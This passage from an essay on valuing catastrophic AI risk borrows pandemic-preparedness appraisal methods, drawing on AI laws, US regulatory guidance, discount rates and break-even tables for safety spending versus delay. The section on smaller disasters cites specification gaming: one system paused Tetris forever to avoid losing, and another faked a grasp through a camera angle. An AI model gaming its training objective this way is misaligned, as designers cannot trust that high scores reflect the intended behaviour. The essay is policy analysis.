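AI laws since then have not required such a valuation. The European Commission's April 2021 impact assessment for the EU AI Act estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system costing €170,000, but put no money value on a catastrophe. The assessment did not cover the duties on the most capable general-purpose models, which were added later, during negotiations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously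 injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Those thresholds determine what developers must plan for and disclose, but do not measure how likely such an incident is.

Britain's 2023 National Risk Register classed AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge rather than a single emergency. It therefore gave AI no likelihood score or reasonable worst-case scenario, though it included both for a pandemic. Omitting them avoids false precision but leaves departments without an estimate of the risk to use in budgeting.

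Circular A-4, the US guidance for weighing the costs and benefits of federal regulations, briefly changed in ways that would have given catastrophes more weight. The 2003 version treats risk neutrality as generally appropriate, so a small chance of a huge loss counts the same as a certain loss of the same average size. In 2023, OMB, the White House budget office, removed that statement and explained how to adjust for risk aversion. It also replaced discount rates of 3% and 7% with a rate of 2% that falls to 1.1% in the distant future, according to National Law Review. LawAI, a legal research group, had urged OMB to go further and make clear that agencies should consider catastrophic and existential threats even when they are very unlikely.

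Robinson notes in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that the Trump administration withdrew the 2023 revision of Circular A-4 in early 2025. OMB reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. How much this matters depends on the size of the loss. For the revision, OMB used 158 studies to estimate how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises, and settled on an elasticity of 1.4. If an agency used that figure for risk aversion, a 1% chance of losing 80% of consumption would be as bad as a certain loss of 2.2%, compared with 0.8% under risk neutrality.

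The discount rate matters less for a catastrophe that may be only a decade away. Shulman and Thornley use the 7% rate from the old guidance, and their estimate still passes a cost-benefit test. At 2%, the $646 billion would be about $1 trillion.

The circular also covers only regulations, so Congress could still pass an AI law or set a safety budget without any such analysis.

Public spending on AI safety has been small. Britain gave the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute an initial £100 million in 2023, and the US National Science Foundation offered $20 million in safety research grants. Shulman and Thornley put worldwide spending on reducing catastrophic AI risk at under $100 million a year, though that figure relies partly on an estimate for 2020. The Indian newspaper DT Next put spending at 0.03% of what Jones had said could be justified. If the newspaper meant 1% of American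 GDP, spending was about $85 million a year. Such totals depend heavily on whether they include AI companies' spending on the safety of their own products.

### Where the likeness holds

AI catastrophe shares most of the features that made pandemics easy to neglect. Officials could at least read about the 1918 flu, whereas AI has never killed millions of people. If a government laboratory finds a dangerous flaw and the developer fixes it, the laboratory's cost appears in that year's budget, but voters never see the disaster the fix may have prevented.

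Countries can free ride on AI safety too, since anyone can use a published method for making models safer. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost. But they think Americans would gain from the $400 billion package even if no other country contributed. If so, free riding is a weak reason for the United States not to fund it, just as it is for vaccine capacity.

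Shulman and Thornley hope that campaigners can get governments to apply cost-benefit analysis to catastrophes. The pandemic record is discouraging, because a favourable benefit-cost ratio has rarely been enough to persuade the people who set budgets, though it may persuade the civil servants who have to apply such tests.

The clearest difference between pandemic risk and AI risk is political attention. Before 2020, few politicians outside health ministries talked about pandemics unless one was under way. By 2026 heads of government were discussing catastrophic AI risk and the leaders of several AI companies had warned about it publicly, so politicians can no longer plausibly claim to be unaware of it. It is less certain that they will keep funding work to reduce it, as the Dutch cuts to pandemic preparedness after COVID-19 suggest.

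### Probabilities without a record

Two models of pandemic risk can differ tenfold in their expected deaths, but modellers can check both against the history of pandemics. They have no comparable record for AI catastrophes. Ord's 10% estimate for AI risk is the product of two judgements, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance that it then leads to an existential catastrophe. Other experts could choose very different values for either, and no data would show which were right.

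Surveys of experts help only a little. Shulman and Thornley note that AI researchers in an earlier survey gave implausibly different answers when the wording changed slightly. They also cite a case in which forecasters underestimated progress, with AI systems scoring above the forecasters' 90% range on two of four benchmarks by June 2022, ten months after the forecasts.

Some economists think putting probabilities on such events is misleading. An appraiser who agrees might turn to the precautionary principle, which calls for strong action against extreme threats even when no one knows how likely they are. Phillips-Robins rejects this approach because officials have to act or not act, and either choice implies a view of the odds. Someone who says the chance of a subway attack is unknowable but still takes the train evidently thinks it is low. Phillips-Robins would have agencies give numbers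 and add a written justification that does not depend on them.

This is a good argument for using rough probabilities, but a decision to take the train shows only that the traveller thinks the risk is below some level. That is often enough for a break-even test.

### When the main cost is delay

The possible danger from AI comes from private companies developing products that could also bring very large benefits. Building vaccine factories costs money but does little other harm, whereas a rule that delayed a powerful AI system might require almost no government spending but cause large losses for everyone else.

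In a 2024 paper, Jones studied AI that makes the economy grow much faster but might kill everyone. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarizes his finding that explosive growth is worth the risk only if people still value extra consumption highly as they get richer, or if AI would greatly lengthen their lives. The second condition could matter a lot, because delaying a system that would cure diseases would also lead to deaths.

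Suppose, for illustration, that AI would raise American growth by one percentage point a year, and a rule delays this by one year. Output in every later year would then be about 1% lower than without the rule, a loss of $280 billion a year at the economy's current size. If output otherwise grows by 1.6% a year, the total loss has a present value of about $5.2 trillion at Shulman and Thornley's 7% discount rate. On their cautious figures, the delay would have to cut the chance of a catastrophe by 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile, compared with only 0.0015 points for their $10 billion of AI safety spending.

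| Chance of an AI catastrophe this decade | Share of the risk that $10 billion of safety spending must remove | Share that a one-year delay must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.015% | 8% |
| 1% | 0.15% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | Over 100% |
| 0.01% | 15% | Over 100% |
| 0.001% | Over 100% | Over 100% |

People whose estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 100 could therefore agree to fund safety research, but they would not agree about a delay. In this example, a one-year delay is worthwhile only if the risk is around 1% or more and the delay removes a good part of it. If AI would add only a tenth as much to growth, the thresholds for delay would be a tenth as high.

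Delay might also fail to reduce the risk. Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggesting that faster growth can be safer, because it shortens the period in which a society is advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Their argument depends on rich societies spending that money, and the pandemic record gives some reason to doubt that they will.

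### Learning from smaller disasters

Outbreaks come in many sizes, so epidemiologists can learn from small ones. SARS and Ebola, for example, exposed weak health systems and helped modellers estimate the harm from larger outbreaks.

AI systems also fail in small ways. Shulman and Thornley describe one system that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing, and another that used a camera angle to make a robot hand appear to grasp an object. Both scored well in training without doing what their designers wanted. Engineers can study why this happens and test remedies. But no one knows how the number of such failures relates to the chance of a catastrophe, so they can't be extrapolated as small epidemics can.

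Governments could improve their pandemic defences after COVID-19, though most did so for only a few years. After an AI catastrophe that killed most people, there might be no government left to learn from it. This is a good reason to spend on AI safety earlier than governments spent on pandemic preparedness. It also makes the spending hard to evaluate, because the years before a catastrophe would look the same whether or not the spending was working.

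### The sceptics' objections applied to AI

REPPARE's main criticisms of pandemic estimates also apply fairly well to the AI literature. A few sources supply most of the probabilities. Shulman and Thornley rely mainly on Ord and cite a survey of AI researchers as support, while Jones cites a later survey of the same kind. Agreement among these estimates is therefore weak evidence, as it was among early estimates of lost income from influenza.

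Some people who produce the estimates have connections to the field that would receive the money. Shulman and Thornley's working paper lists Shulman as an adviser to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded a lot of AI safety work. AI companies have mixed motives too. Strict rules could cost them money, but warnings that their technology is extraordinarily powerful may impress investors, and large companies can afford compliance more easily than small competitors. These interests do not show that the risk is small, and most people who have studied it closely will have some connection to the field.

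The estimates also depend on the assumption that an AI system with the wrong goals would harm people. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* criticises this assumption and analyses the incentives such a system would have to help or harm humans. If it would often have reason to leave them alone, the probabilities in the other papers are too high.

Inflated figures could do more damage in AI policy than in pandemic policy because the sums are much larger. One percent of American GDP is about $280 billion a year, nearly forty times the 2021 global target of $7.3 billion for annual malaria spending. Jones's average of 8.1% would be about $2.3 trillion. AI safety research could not quickly absorb even a small part of that, and a government that tried to spend it would waste most of it. This is a weak objection to budgets of a few hundred million dollars, which are small compared with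 almost anything else a large government buys.

### What an appraiser could reuse

The methods used to appraise pandemic preparedness apply to AI risk better than the numbers do. An appraisal of an AI safety programme should state how much of the risk the programme would have to remove to cover its cost, and give any evidence that it could. If there is none, the government can pay to collect some, for instance by planting known flaws in AI models and measuring how many independent testers find. Otherwise an AI safety institute could spend money for years without learning what its work achieves, as happened with the American preparedness grants.

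A break-even test can be too easy to pass, though, when the probability involved is very small. No experiment could distinguish a programme that lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 65,000 from one that does nothing. With pandemics, the thresholds were often several percent of the loss, and studies of countries' death rates gave some evidence about whether a programme could reach them. For AI, a government has to rely more on intermediate results, such as whether a test catches dangerous behaviour before release, and on comparing safety projects with one another.

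An expected annual loss is less useful for AI than for pandemics, which recur at a steady enough rate to average over centuries. Jones models AI as a single gamble within a decade or two, which fits a technology that is changing quickly. An appraiser who takes this approach should revise the probability often and not treat years without a disaster as evidence that the danger has passed.

The two risks also overlap. Jones's first example of an AI catastrophe is a malicious group that uses AI to design a virus ten times as deadly and infectious as smallpox. Spare vaccine capacity, better protective equipment and early detection would limit the damage from such a virus as well as from a natural one. A health ministry can appraise those measures using the record of past epidemics and count protection against AI-designed diseases as an extra benefit, without agreeing on how likely such diseases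 are.
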